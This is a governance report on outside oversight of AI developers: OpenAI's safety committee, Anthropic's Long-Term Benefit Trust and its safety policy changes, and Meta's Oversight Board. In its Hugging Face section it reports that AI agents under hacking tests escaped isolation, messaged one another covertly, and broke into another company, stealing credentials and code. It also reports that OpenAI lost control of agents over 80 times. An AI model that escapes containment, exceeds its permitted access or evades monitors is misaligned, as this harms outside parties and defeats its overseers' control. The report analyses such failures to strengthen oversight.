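| Membership | The committee belongs to the Foundation's board, not the company's | How many members it has, how long they serve and why the Foundation may remove them |
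| Approval | A contract between the Foundation and the company gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions | Which actions count |
| Releases | The committee can require safeguards or halt a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it | When the company must bring a model to the committee |
| Chair | The chair is not a director of the company but may observe all its board and committee meetings | How long the chair serves |
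| Grounds for decisions | On safety and security, directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, and not shareholders' financial interests | How anyone would establish what a director considered |
| Changes | The Foundation must give the attorney general advance notice of material changes to the committee's authority | How much notice, and whether the attorney general can block a change |

The committee's power over releases is stronger than most of the powers described in earlier sections. It does not depend on whether a model has crossed a threshold, so the committee could stop a release even if OpenAI interpreted the threshold leniently. The committee can also require particular safeguards.

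The approval right is less secure. It rests on a contract between the Foundation and the company, and nearly the same people sit on both boards, so they could agree to change it. The attorney general would receive any material amendment, and would get advance notice if it materially changed the committee's authority, but one day's notice might be enough. The Foundation must give at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control of the company or a change to its mission, and the attorney general can hire experts at the Foundation's expense to review either change. Neither the 21-day notice nor the expert review applies to a change in the committee's authority.

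The rule about the mission also has limits. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as capable as people across most work, benefits all of humanity. The rule bars a director from voting for an early release because it would raise the share price. But a director could still vote for the release out of a sincere belief that humanity benefits if OpenAI stays ahead of less careful rivals, and shareholders would be just as pleased.

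The largest gap is that the meaning of "safety and security" is unclear. If OpenAI wanted to relax its refusals for verified virology laboratories, as in the earlier example, its managers could call this either a safety action that needs the committee's approval or an ordinary product decision that does not. OpenAI has not published the contract or the 2024 resolution that set out the committee's powers, so outsiders cannot tell which interpretation would apply.

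### Two formal requests for delay

The best evidence that the committee uses its authority is Kolter's trial testimony from May 2026, in a lawsuit that OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk brought over the company's move away from its nonprofit origins. Kolter said that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay" of a model, and that its requests for more information before a final review had caused delays on many other occasions. He said he had met no pushback. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group of lawyers and advocates who criticised the restructuring, quotes this testimony from the transcript and accepts it as an encouraging sign.

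Kolter's account, given under oath, makes it hard to dismiss the committee as merely symbolic. However, the public does not know which models he meant, how long the delays lasted or whether OpenAI changed anything during them. The lack of pushback could mean that the company respects the committee, or that the committee has asked only for delays that caused the company little difficulty.

A refusal that cost OpenAI a great deal would be a harder test, and the nonprofit's board has failed a similar one. In November 2023 the board used its legal authority to dismiss Altman. Almost all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had voted against him lost their seats. A committee that blocked a flagship model could expect similar pressure. OpenAI is reportedly planning to sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner, which would give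 many more people a financial stake in the company. Not For Private Gain asks OpenAI to confirm that the committee's contractual rights would survive the sale.

OpenAI could publish a yearly list of the delays its committee required, with the reason for each and what the company did in response, so that outsiders could study the committee as they have studied the FDA's committees. The list would not need to reveal how any model works.

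### Members, staff and conflicts

The committee's members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company. The Foundation has, however, hired people to give away money. At the Musk trial, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, called the Foundation a "grantmaking organization" and described the company as the part of OpenAI that ensures safety. Without staff to help them with oversight, members are likely to defer to the company's analysis.

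The agreement gives the Foundation the means to staff the committee, so if the committee has no staff, the Foundation has chosen not to provide any. The company must give the Foundation, free of charge, the staff and other resources it reasonably needs for its mission, including access to research and models. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. The Foundation also owns a stake in the company worth close to $200 billion, so it could hire its own engineers, whose promotions would not depend on the company.

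The overlap between the boards makes that choice easier to understand. Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, an advocacy site that grades OpenAI on its promises. These directors would be asking themselves for money and staff. They must take annual training in their separate duties to the two bodies, but the company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide it.

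Some directors also run firms that buy from OpenAI. David Vélez of the digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of the bank BNY joined both boards in July 2026, and OpenAI presents both firms as customers on its website. D'Angelo's company, Quora, offers OpenAI's models through its Poe app. A customer has a weaker interest in a launch than a shareholder does, but a bank that builds its services on OpenAI's models still has a reason to dislike delays.

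The agreement requires most of the company's directors to be independent but lets the company's board decide who qualifies. Altman is the only director who works for the company. Not For Private Gain argues that most directors nonetheless have business ties to OpenAI or financial interests in its sector that could affect their judgement. OpenAI has not published the details of its conflict-of-interest policy, whereas the FDA must publish its conflict-of-interest waivers.

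### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved around 700 agents. They stole internal credentials and copied private code.

OpenAI had several earlier chances to intervene, according to the sequence that Not For Private Gain assembled from OpenAI's reports and press coverage:

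- From 12 May, agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged messages on an improvised board. An OpenAI team noticed that month but did not grasp what it meant.
- On 27 June, staff responding to suspicious activity traced it to the evaluation but advised that they did not need to stop it.
- On 4 July, agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed the hacking tests three days later.
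- On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed the attack. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible.

OpenAI also acknowledged that the monitors that read its models' written reasoning were not running on these evaluations.

The decisions to continue and resume the tests were about safety and security in any ordinary sense. Nobody has said publicly whether the committee knew about them or about the earlier escapes. OpenAI has said only that the committee is overseeing its investigation of the incident. If members knew and let the tests continue, they made a serious misjudgement, and OpenAI might need different members. Otherwise, the committee needs a rule requiring staff to tell it about such decisions and incidents.

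The committee's power to halt a release could not have helped, because OpenAI had not released the models. The 2024 resolution also covers model development, so the committee probably had authority over the tests. But part-time directors cannot approve each of the thousands of experiments OpenAI runs. Nuclear regulators handle this problem by setting criteria for which changes a plant owner must get approved. OpenAI could similarly require staff to stop a test whenever an agent reaches a network it should not be able to reach, report the incident to the committee the same day, and restart only with the committee's consent. Under such a rule, the tests would not have resumed on 7 July unless the committee had agreed.

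The committee also depends on the company's own risk specialists. The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and divided the work among other teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team, according to an update to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). It is unclear how much of the team's work moved elsewhere.

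### Two safety frameworks

OpenAI's main safety constraints are in its Preparedness Framework, which it last revised in April 2025. The framework defines "high" and "critical" levels of dangerous capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI research. An advisory group of employees examines the evidence and makes recommendations, senior managers decide, and the committee can review their decisions. Proposed changes to the framework go through the same process.

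Managers can therefore change the constraints without the committee's prior consent, unless the 2025 agreement changed this. It may have, because rewriting the framework looks like an action "relating to safety and security". OpenAI has not updated the framework to reflect the agreement, and the April 2025 version still describes a corporate structure that no longer exists. That version also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. An independent board ought to examine any such adjustment before OpenAI makes it.

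In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with California's Senate Bill 53 and the European Union's Code of Practice. A company that breaks its own published framework can face penalties under the California law. Not For Private Gain compared the two documents and found the new one narrower in four ways:

- It omits the commitment to stop further development of a model that reaches a critical level.
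- It provides that OpenAI "may" seek outside input, where the older framework commits it to working with outside testers.
- It does not make the employee advisory group responsible for judging threats, thresholds and safeguards.
- It applies largely to models that OpenAI releases, while the older framework also covers models it uses internally.

Not For Private Gain calls the newer document watered down and treats it as a retreat. I think that overstates the change a little, since the Preparedness Framework remains in force and any company would promise less in a document that carries penalties. But the gap between the two documents makes the committee more important. If California can penalise OpenAI only for breaking the newer, narrower one, the committee may be the main body able to enforce the rest of the Preparedness Framework, including the commitment to stop at a critical level.

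That commitment became relevant in August 2026, when OpenAI made a preliminary finding that its next model, Astra, might have critical cyber capabilities. The framework specified no safeguards for that level because OpenAI had planned to add them before a model reached it. The company paused some training and testing, and on 18 August it promised to adopt new safeguards and revise the framework. It restarted its largest training run ten days later.

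*Not For Private Gain* objects that OpenAI was improvising safeguards it should have set in advance. The objection is sound, but a board with authority over constraint changes would have had the same problem, because it cannot approve a standard that nobody has written. It could, however, have required OpenAI to write one earlier. The framework calls for a review at least once a year, and by September its text was 17 months old.

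### Paul Christiano joins the committee

On 9 September 2026, Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board and the committee. He is among the best-known researchers on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, and he led OpenAI's early work on it before leaving in 2021. The agreement required the Foundation to have, by late October, a second director who did not sit on the company's board, and his appointment met that requirement.

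In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Christiano wrote that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years, but stressed that these were rough personal estimates. He added that the world should judge OpenAI by behaviour that outsiders can verify. These views make it difficult to argue that the Foundation picked him because he already shared management's outlook.

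Christiano's government work may also create a conflict of interest. In April 2024 the Commerce Department named him head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center tests frontier models, including OpenAI's. Bloomberg still called him a US AI adviser in its headline about his appointment to the board. His statement mentions neither a government post nor any arrangement for conflicts of interest. Anyone who tests a company's models for the government while helping to oversee the company has a conflict, so OpenAI should say when any such work ended or, if it hasn't, what he must stay out of.

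With Christiano and Kolter, the committee has at least two members who can question technical evidence in detail. But the agreement does not protect either from removal. It names Kolter as chair only at the restructuring, and the other directors could replace him later. His successor would also have to come from outside the company's board. This limits their choice and gives him a little security.

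### The letter from three dismissed employees

In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The three then wrote to the committee and two other OpenAI advisory bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they argued that the abrupt dismissals had made colleagues afraid to raise concerns or work with outside experts.

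In much of the letter, they respond to accusations against them. All three denied leaking information to the press about a new type of model that is harder to monitor. Korbak and Balesni said their contacts with outside organisations were part of their jobs, and Balesni said he had discussed his contacts with board members and senior executives. Wang said she had accidentally opened an executive's sensitive email through access that the IT department had failed to remove, and had reported it within minutes.

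These are the employees' own accounts, and outsiders cannot check them without OpenAI's evidence. The committee appears not to have replied publicly. In November an OpenAI spokesperson responded to criticism of the company's work with outside evaluators, but the statement quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) does not address the dismissals.

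Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, one of the outside groups that examined the Hugging Face incident, and the committee was overseeing OpenAI's own investigation of that incident. The company thus dismissed someone who had been giving outsiders information about a matter before the committee. It may have had good reasons, but a board that relies on staff for bad news needs to know why such a person is leaving, preferably in advance.

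The 2025 agreement does not give employees a protected way to contact the committee or require the company to consult it before dismissing safety staff. Korbak and colleagues asked for clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety groups, a more modest measure than the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's dissent procedures. They also urged OpenAI not to develop models whose reasoning is harder to monitor, and to keep its promise to bring in outside evaluators.

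### Embedded assessors

On 12 September, Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". The programme that followed is more limited. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four organisations whose staff will work inside the company. Apollo Research will look for signs that models could secretly work against their developers. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for success at tasks. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Transluce will examine the company's alignment tests.

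Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot starting in early December. Transluce staff get access to several models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI approves the individual assessors and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce takes no payment. It controls its own report, but OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information. Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models, but it can disclose which requests OpenAI refused and how the restrictions affected its conclusions.

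Transluce can take disputes about access or redactions to the committee, directly if necessary, and the committee will receive the unredacted findings. This will be the first time on public record that the committee gets technical evidence about internal models from people the company does not employ, which partly makes up for its apparent lack of staff. But the committee did not choose Transluce's questions, and six weeks of work on one set of tests cannot replace people who follow the company all year.

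Critics focused on how the programme differed from Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the internal messages where staff discuss their work. Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance. They can publish what employees tell them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently.

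OpenAI's spokesperson replied that such assessments have no standards yet and that the company expects to deepen them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that their access falls short of the September promise, even if it satisfies OpenAI's commitments under a voluntary White House accord.

The restrictions on talking to employees seem the most damaging. Staff knew about the warning signs before the Hugging Face attack but did not understand their importance or did not stop the tests. An assessor would be more likely to hear about such signs in conversation than to find them in prepared documents. The committee could address this itself by asking OpenAI to let assessors speak to any employee, on condition that the assessors report confidential material only to the committee.

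### California's lawsuit

On the day OpenAI announced the assessors, Bonta sued the Foundation and the company over the Hugging Face attack. His office had subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was foreseeable, that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and that it misled the public about its safeguards. The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation by handing over little beyond public information and redacted messages. No court has ruled on these allegations.

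The complaint repeats Christiano's warning about a catastrophic loss of control word for word, but attributes it to current and former employees. A member of the committee has in effect given the state evidence that the danger is serious.

Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that Bonta based his legal claims on California's law against unfair business practices and the law of public nuisance. He did not base them on the 2025 agreement, perhaps because it gives the committee powers but does not define what it must do with them, so a failure to act is hard to call a breach. The state wants up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, restitution, any profits from the alleged violations, and court orders to stop the practices. For a company of OpenAI's size, the orders would probably matter more than the fines, since a judge could impose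 monitoring or reporting duties that the agreement lacks.

According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. Nobody outside the company knows how many of them reached the committee. The agreement requires OpenAI to publish a report on its mission at least once a year, and the company could disclose the number there. The first anniversary of the restructuring passed on 28 October, and by early December OpenAI did not appear to have published a report.

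## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and changes to its safety policy

Anthropic published the first frontier safety policy in September 2023 and rewrote it in February 2026. The company's directors approve changes to the policy. They must first consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of up to five people with no financial stake in Anthropic, but they do not need its agreement. However, the trust chooses most of the directors. Unlike OpenAI's committee, it has no general power to halt a release.

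### Trustees and the directors they choose

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' profits against its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust to keep that balance. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October before it sold shares to the public, the trust holds a special class of stock that earns no money but lets the trust elect and remove certain directors.

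The founders helped select the first trustees (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI*). Trustees now choose new ones by majority vote, after notifying the board's nominating committee. They serve one-year terms, renewable indefinitely, and one of the five seats was empty when the company filed its final prospectus in November (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). Their terms are much shorter than the 14 years a Federal Reserve governor serves. However, trustees depend on each other for reappointment, not on the company, so a trustee who annoys Anthropic's managers will not necessarily lose the seat.

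The board has seven seats, and the trust has the right to fill four of them. In early October 2026 the trust's directors were Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former White House official; and Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Its fourth seat had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post by the pseudonymous author loops (2026). The trust had therefore lacked a majority for more than four months. The other three directors were Dario Amodei, the chief executive, who could break a tie; his sister Daniela Amodei, the president; and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had elected.

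Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November under a new charter. The trust still nominates the director for the fourth seat, but the board's nominating committee must now consent to the appointment and to any removal, Ortutay (2026) explains in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*. Ortutay expects the founders to control this committee. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors on it, but KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic is using an exemption to include Daniela Amodei.

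The trust can therefore install and remove only three of the seven directors on its own. If the board were about to loosen a constraint, the trust could replace those three with opponents of the change and still be outvoted four to three. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, made a similar point to Ortutay, saying that trustees who disagree with the company would have to go through the effort of removing directors and might not be able to remove a majority.

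### The founders' share and the override

The new charter also gives a single special share to a company owned by the seven co-founders. The share carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the three directors whom the trust does not choose, but it gives no right to profits. Ordinary voting shares carry the other 49.9%. Zinner reports that Amazon and Google own 14.6% and 13.4% of Anthropic, but their class of stock has no vote on general matters. If most of the founders cannot agree, the special share's votes generally follow those of the ordinary shares, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026).

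This arrangement would let the founders keep an expensive safety constraint that other shareholders wanted to drop, but it would equally protect them if they wanted to drop it themselves. The trust and the question of who can overrule it therefore matter more than they would in an ordinary public company.

At first, a supermajority of Anthropic's stockholders could override the trustees. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes how the required share would grow as the technology became more powerful. AI Lab Watch, a site that followed AI companies' safety practices, objected that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had never shown the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. Fortune (June 2026) still described a supermajority of investors as able to end the arrangement.

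Outsiders could not check the details. That autumn, loops found no override in the company's charter and concluded that it must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. A Wall Street Journal article criticized the same secrecy four days before the October filing; it appeared in German as Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026).

Mowshowitz's reading in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) is that the founders can now overrule the trust if the employees join them. Employees receive a separate class of stock that votes only on certain limited matters and pays nothing. An override by insiders is safer than the old one if the main danger is investors who want faster profits, but less reassuring if the danger is a mistake by the founders, because employees may side with them. Almost all of OpenAI's staff sided with Sam Altman when the board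 dismissed him in 2023, and Anthropic's employees also own shares whose value could fall if the trust blocked a major model.

### Three powers over safety decisions

Most of Anthropic's safety constraints are in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. The version in force since 8 July 2026 gives the trust a different role in each kind of decision. The responsible scaling officer in the table is an employee who oversees the policy.

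| Decision | Who makes it | The trust's role |
|---|---|---|
| Change the policy | The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer propose; the board approves | The board consults it |
| Interpret the policy | The responsible scaling officer | None |
| Approve an ordinary risk report | The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer | They inform it afterwards |
| Approve a risk report that relies heavily on the risk rivals already create | The board, as well as the two officials | It must approve |
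| Choose outside reviewers for a risk report | The company, after consulting the board | It must approve, and it can request a review |

The trust has only advisory authority over the policy's text. The board does not have to publish the trust's advice or explain a decision to reject it. Anthropic must publish each new version of the policy, with a list of changes, no later than the day it takes effect, so the public may not learn that a constraint has been loosened until that day.

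Every three to six months Anthropic publishes a risk report, which describes the dangers of its models, its protections and its reasons for continuing. If an argument about marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what already exists, plays a major role in a decision to proceed, both the board and the trust must approve the report. This gives the trust a veto but no other power over the decision. For example, if a rival's model already helps novices with pathogens, Anthropic could argue that releasing a similar model adds little danger, even though the total danger is high. The argument may be correct, but every developer can use it about the others, and a series of small additions can leave the public facing a risk that nobody approved.

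A veto makes sense here because a company in a race is poorly placed to judge its own justification for taking a risk. But the responsible scaling officer interprets the policy, so an employee would normally decide whether marginal risk plays a "major" role. Anthropic can also release a model between risk reports. If the model is significantly more capable than its predecessors, the company must publish an analysis of its risks, but the requirement for the trust's approval applies to the risk reports.

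Under the third power, which dates from 29 April 2026, the trust can request an outside review of all or part of a risk report, and Anthropic needs the trust's approval for the reviewers. The company must also brief the trustees regularly. Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks for their comments within 30 days. Anthropic hopes eventually to have reviews finished before the trust considers a report but does not yet promise this. The trustees could ensure it themselves by withholding approval until the review arrives.

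Many changes to safety constraints would never reach the trust. The protections listed in the policy already include special access for trusted users, with exemptions from the filters that block dangerous answers. Anthropic could therefore probably relax its refusals for verified virology laboratories without amending the policy. Staff could make the change and describe it in the next risk report. The policy calls for "a strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase risk, but it leaves employees to judge whether the attempt has succeeded.

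### The rewrite of February 2026

The old policy defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), sets of protections that became stricter as models became more dangerous. If a model reached a capability threshold, Anthropic had committed not to train or deploy it until adequate safeguards were ready. But a footnote allowed the company to lower the requirements if a rival passed the same threshold without equivalent protections.

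The February version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The two differ most for AI that could automate AI research. The policy recommends that the industry make a strong argument that such AI would not make users significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, even if a leading state backed them. Anthropic itself promises security research, thorough records of its AI development, alignment tests and published risk reports, but states that it "cannot unilaterally make guarantees" about safety at that level.

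A new document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, sets out goals for improving protections. Anthropic describes them as public goals rather than hard commitments, and promises to grade its own progress. It also says it will try not to weaken a goal merely because it has failed to reach it.

Some commitments to delay survive, but they depend on competitors. For models that can automate AI research, Anthropic will delay development and release if necessary in two situations:

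- it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, and it cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained;
- it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, and its own protections are worse than theirs.

Neither covers a close race in which at least one rival is careless, which is the situation Anthropic says it is preparing for. The company can still pause voluntarily, and in April it added wording to make this clearer.

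Anthropic said it rewrote the policy in response to a collective action problem. If one developer stopped to build safeguards while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. The company acknowledged that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It also argued that fixed lists of future safeguards had proved too rigid, and that developers should instead have to argue convincingly for safety.

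The second reason is fairly strong. Nobody can list in 2026 every protection that a much more capable model will need, and a company can satisfy an outdated list without being safe. The first reason is more troubling. A unilateral pause might achieve little, but Anthropic knew it had competitors when it made the original promise. This is the credible commitment problem again, since the company that made the promise could also withdraw it.

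At the time, Chris Painter, METR's policy director, told Time magazine he was worried that without thresholds that could force a halt, danger might build up gradually with no single moment that raised the alarm. In November, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, speaking to Ortutay, asked whether competition from less restrictive Chinese models would make American companies reconsider their guardrails. Nine months earlier, Anthropic had cited competition as a reason for changing its policy.

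The amendment rule required the board's approval after consultation with the trust. The policy's changelog does not record how directors voted or what the trustees advised, so outsiders cannot tell whether they supported the change, opposed it or asked for something in return. The trust's directors could not have outvoted the others, because the trust did not appoint Narasimhan, the last of its four directors, until April. Anthropic announced that appointment as the trust's own.

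The rewrite also added oversight by introducing risk reports and requiring the trust to approve those that rely on marginal risk. Anthropic removed a rule that could have stopped it, but gave an outside group a say over the argument it would use to continue. This is a considerable improvement for a company that was going to abandon the old rule anyway. A board with binding authority over the amendment might have kept the old rule until the new checks had worked for a year, or required a public test for deciding when a rival's conduct justifies going ahead.

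### Smaller changes

Most amendments have been much narrower. Anthropic keeps a public log of them, and the four below all loosened something.

| Date | Change | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Full evaluations every six months instead of every three | Frequent deadlines led to rushed tests |
| March 2025 | No more commitment to define the next level's tests before reaching the current level | Capability thresholds do not arrive in neat levels |
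| May 2025 | The ASL-3 security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | The dangers at that level do not depend mainly on theft by employees |
| July 2026 | Complete risk reports go to at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance | Some details are too sensitive to share so widely |

The most instructive change came in May 2025. The standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state from the threats it covered. Anthropic extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state, and called this a minor revision to a footnote. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model for which it activated ASL-3 protections. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, complained that the company had weakened the standard just before it had to meet it.

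Anthropic's technical argument was reasonable. The danger at that level came from large numbers of people getting weapons advice from an unprotected model, and a trick that defeats the filters could cause this more easily than a theft could. Few employees would be able to steal the model anyway. But when a developer decides that a requirement is unnecessary just before it applies, the developer may be right or may have been unable to meet it in time. An independent reviewer could have asked whether, and when, security staff concluded that they could not meet the old standard.

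The change to the evaluation deadline raises a similar question on a smaller scale. Anthropic disclosed in 2024 that it had finished one round of tests three days late, and the next version of the policy doubled the interval between tests. A regulator would be uneasy about an operator that missed a deadline and then gave itself more time, even though a three-day delay hardly matters and Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing it.

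It is not always obvious whether a change tightens or loosens a constraint. In February 2026 the stricter threshold for biological and chemical weapons applied to a model that could "significantly help" capable teams make weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. Since May it has applied to a model that can replace the rare specialists whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit, for weapons at least as bad as COVID-19. A model that gives significant help without replacing a specialist might have crossed the February threshold but not the May one, but the new wording also covers less destructive weapons. Anthropic said it made the change to follow the threat more closely. Judging whether the change loosened the constraint overall would take a biologist with access to the company's test results.

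Anthropic has also revised its threshold for automated AI research twice since February. The threshold affects oversight as well as safeguards, because an outside review is compulsory only when a model crosses it and the published report omits important information. Anthropic can therefore change when it must submit to review by redefining the threshold. The trust's right to request a review at any time is a useful defence against this.

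The same amendment rule applies to every change, from a footnote to a complete rewrite. Anthropic has no test like the nuclear rule 50.59 that would require the trust's consent for a major loosening and leave minor corrections to the board.

### Reviewers and METR's embedded staff

The policy's rules on reviewers' conflicts of interest are stricter in some respects than those for the FDA's committees. The policy bars the reviewing organisation, the people who do the review and anyone above them in the organisation from having a financial interest in Anthropic. It also bars those people from being a relative, partner or housemate of anyone at Anthropic. Reviewers should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for their income and reputation. The policy has no provision for waiving a conflict.

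Under the income rule, an organisation that earned most, but not all, of its money from AI companies could still qualify. But the field is so small that a complete ban on such income might leave nobody who understands the tests. The trust's approval of reviewers helps because it prevents the company from seeking out a lenient one by itself, as drug companies can do with ethics boards.

Reviewers judge whether a report contains enough information, whether its reasoning is sound and whether the redactions are justified. Anthropic asks them to publish their findings. They must protect confidential information, but the company may not otherwise restrict what they write, including criticism of how it treated them. If several reviewers divide a report, each section needs only one reader, so perhaps nobody outside the company would assess the whole argument.

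In October 2026 Anthropic went further than its policy required. It announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff had received access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto the METR staff's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI's assessors, who started later, work under tighter limits on conversations with staff.

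METR's staff are only partly like bank examiners, because they are at Anthropic by invitation, while examiners work for the government and a bank cannot end the arrangement. Kwak's account of bank regulation also suggests that people who work beside a company's staff every day may come to share their outlook. METR could reduce that risk by rotating the six staff members and having colleagues who have never worked at Anthropic check their conclusions.

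Embedded staff could still give the trust information that has not passed through management, which it badly needs. The policy does not provide for this. It gives the trust approval over the reviewers of risk reports but does not mention embedded evaluators. Employees can report a breach of the policy to the responsible scaling officer, another executive or, in some cases, a director, but not to a trustee. Mowshowitz concludes from the October filing that Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators on its own but treats other measures to slow frontier development as something the whole industry must do together.

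### A safety body or a governance body

Anthropic describes the trustees as experts in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. In its announcement about Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, Anthropic calls the trust a check on how the company develops and deploys AI. In 2026 the trust gained powers to choose technical reviewers and approve arguments about catastrophic risk, which support that description because a purely corporate body would have no reason to do either.

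Mowshowitz disagrees, calling the trust "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The trustees' careers mostly support him. Neil Buddy Shah, the chair, comes from global health, and Bernanke is an economist. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, whose appointment Anthropic (2026) announced in January, is a former justice of California's Supreme Court. He knows oversight unusually well from his research on the independence of health agencies, and he helped lead a 2025 report to California's governor on regulating frontier AI. But none of the three is a technical AI researcher. Paul Christiano, now on OpenAI's safety committee, was one of the first trustees but left in 2024.

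KSL reports that the board's safety and risk committee consists of Narasimhan and Liddell. Narasimhan has relevant experience from years of getting medicines through strict regulators, but neither he nor Liddell could easily tell whether a test for a model's hidden goals had worked, so both would have to rely on Anthropic's staff or on outsiders.

A good argument for generalist trustees is that decisions about marginal risk involve values as well as facts, and a former judge may be better than a machine learning researcher at recognising a weak excuse. Specialists can answer the technical questions. Tucker would probably prefer trustees with a broad public background to a panel drawn from the small circle of people who build AI or hope to. But generalists need specialists who work for them, and the policy offers the trust briefings from the company and reviews on request, but no permanent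 staff of its own.

The present evidence favors Mowshowitz's view. The trust's strongest power is still choosing directors, and Popular AI reports that the October filing expressly denies it authority over strategy or daily management. Even the directors may not decide the most important questions. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement for management to defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model.

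Anthropic could make the trust a safety body without changing its charter. It could amend the safety policy to require the trust's consent for any major loosening, let METR's embedded staff report directly to the trustees, and pay for technical advisers whom the trustees choose. The trust could also fill its empty seat with someone who has tested frontier models, without waiting for the company.

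## Meta's Oversight Board

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and Threads, has paid for an outside review board for longer than any AI developer has. Its Oversight Board began work in 2020. The board makes binding decisions about whether particular posts should stay up. It also advises on the content rules themselves, but Meta may reject that advice. Changing a content rule is Meta's closest equivalent to changing an AI safety constraint, so the board has only advisory authority over the kind of decision that an AI review board would exist to make.

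### The trust and the members

Meta set up a trust in Delaware in October 2019 to hold the board's money. The trust owns a company that employs the staff and signs contracts with the members. Meta cannot take back what it has paid in. But under the current trust agreement (Oversight Board, 2026), Meta has no duty to add more, except for certain insurance costs.

Three to six individual trustees direct the trust, alongside a trust company that manages the investments. Meta appoints them. Each earns $200,000 a year, or $220,000 for the chair, before adjustment for inflation. A trustee's first term lasts two years and later terms last three. Meta can tell a trustee to resign, without giving a reason, in the last six months of any term and in the first 12 months of any term after the first. It can therefore do so during 18 of the 36 months of a second term. The agreement's wording suggests that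 the 12-month window was six months until an amendment in December 2025.

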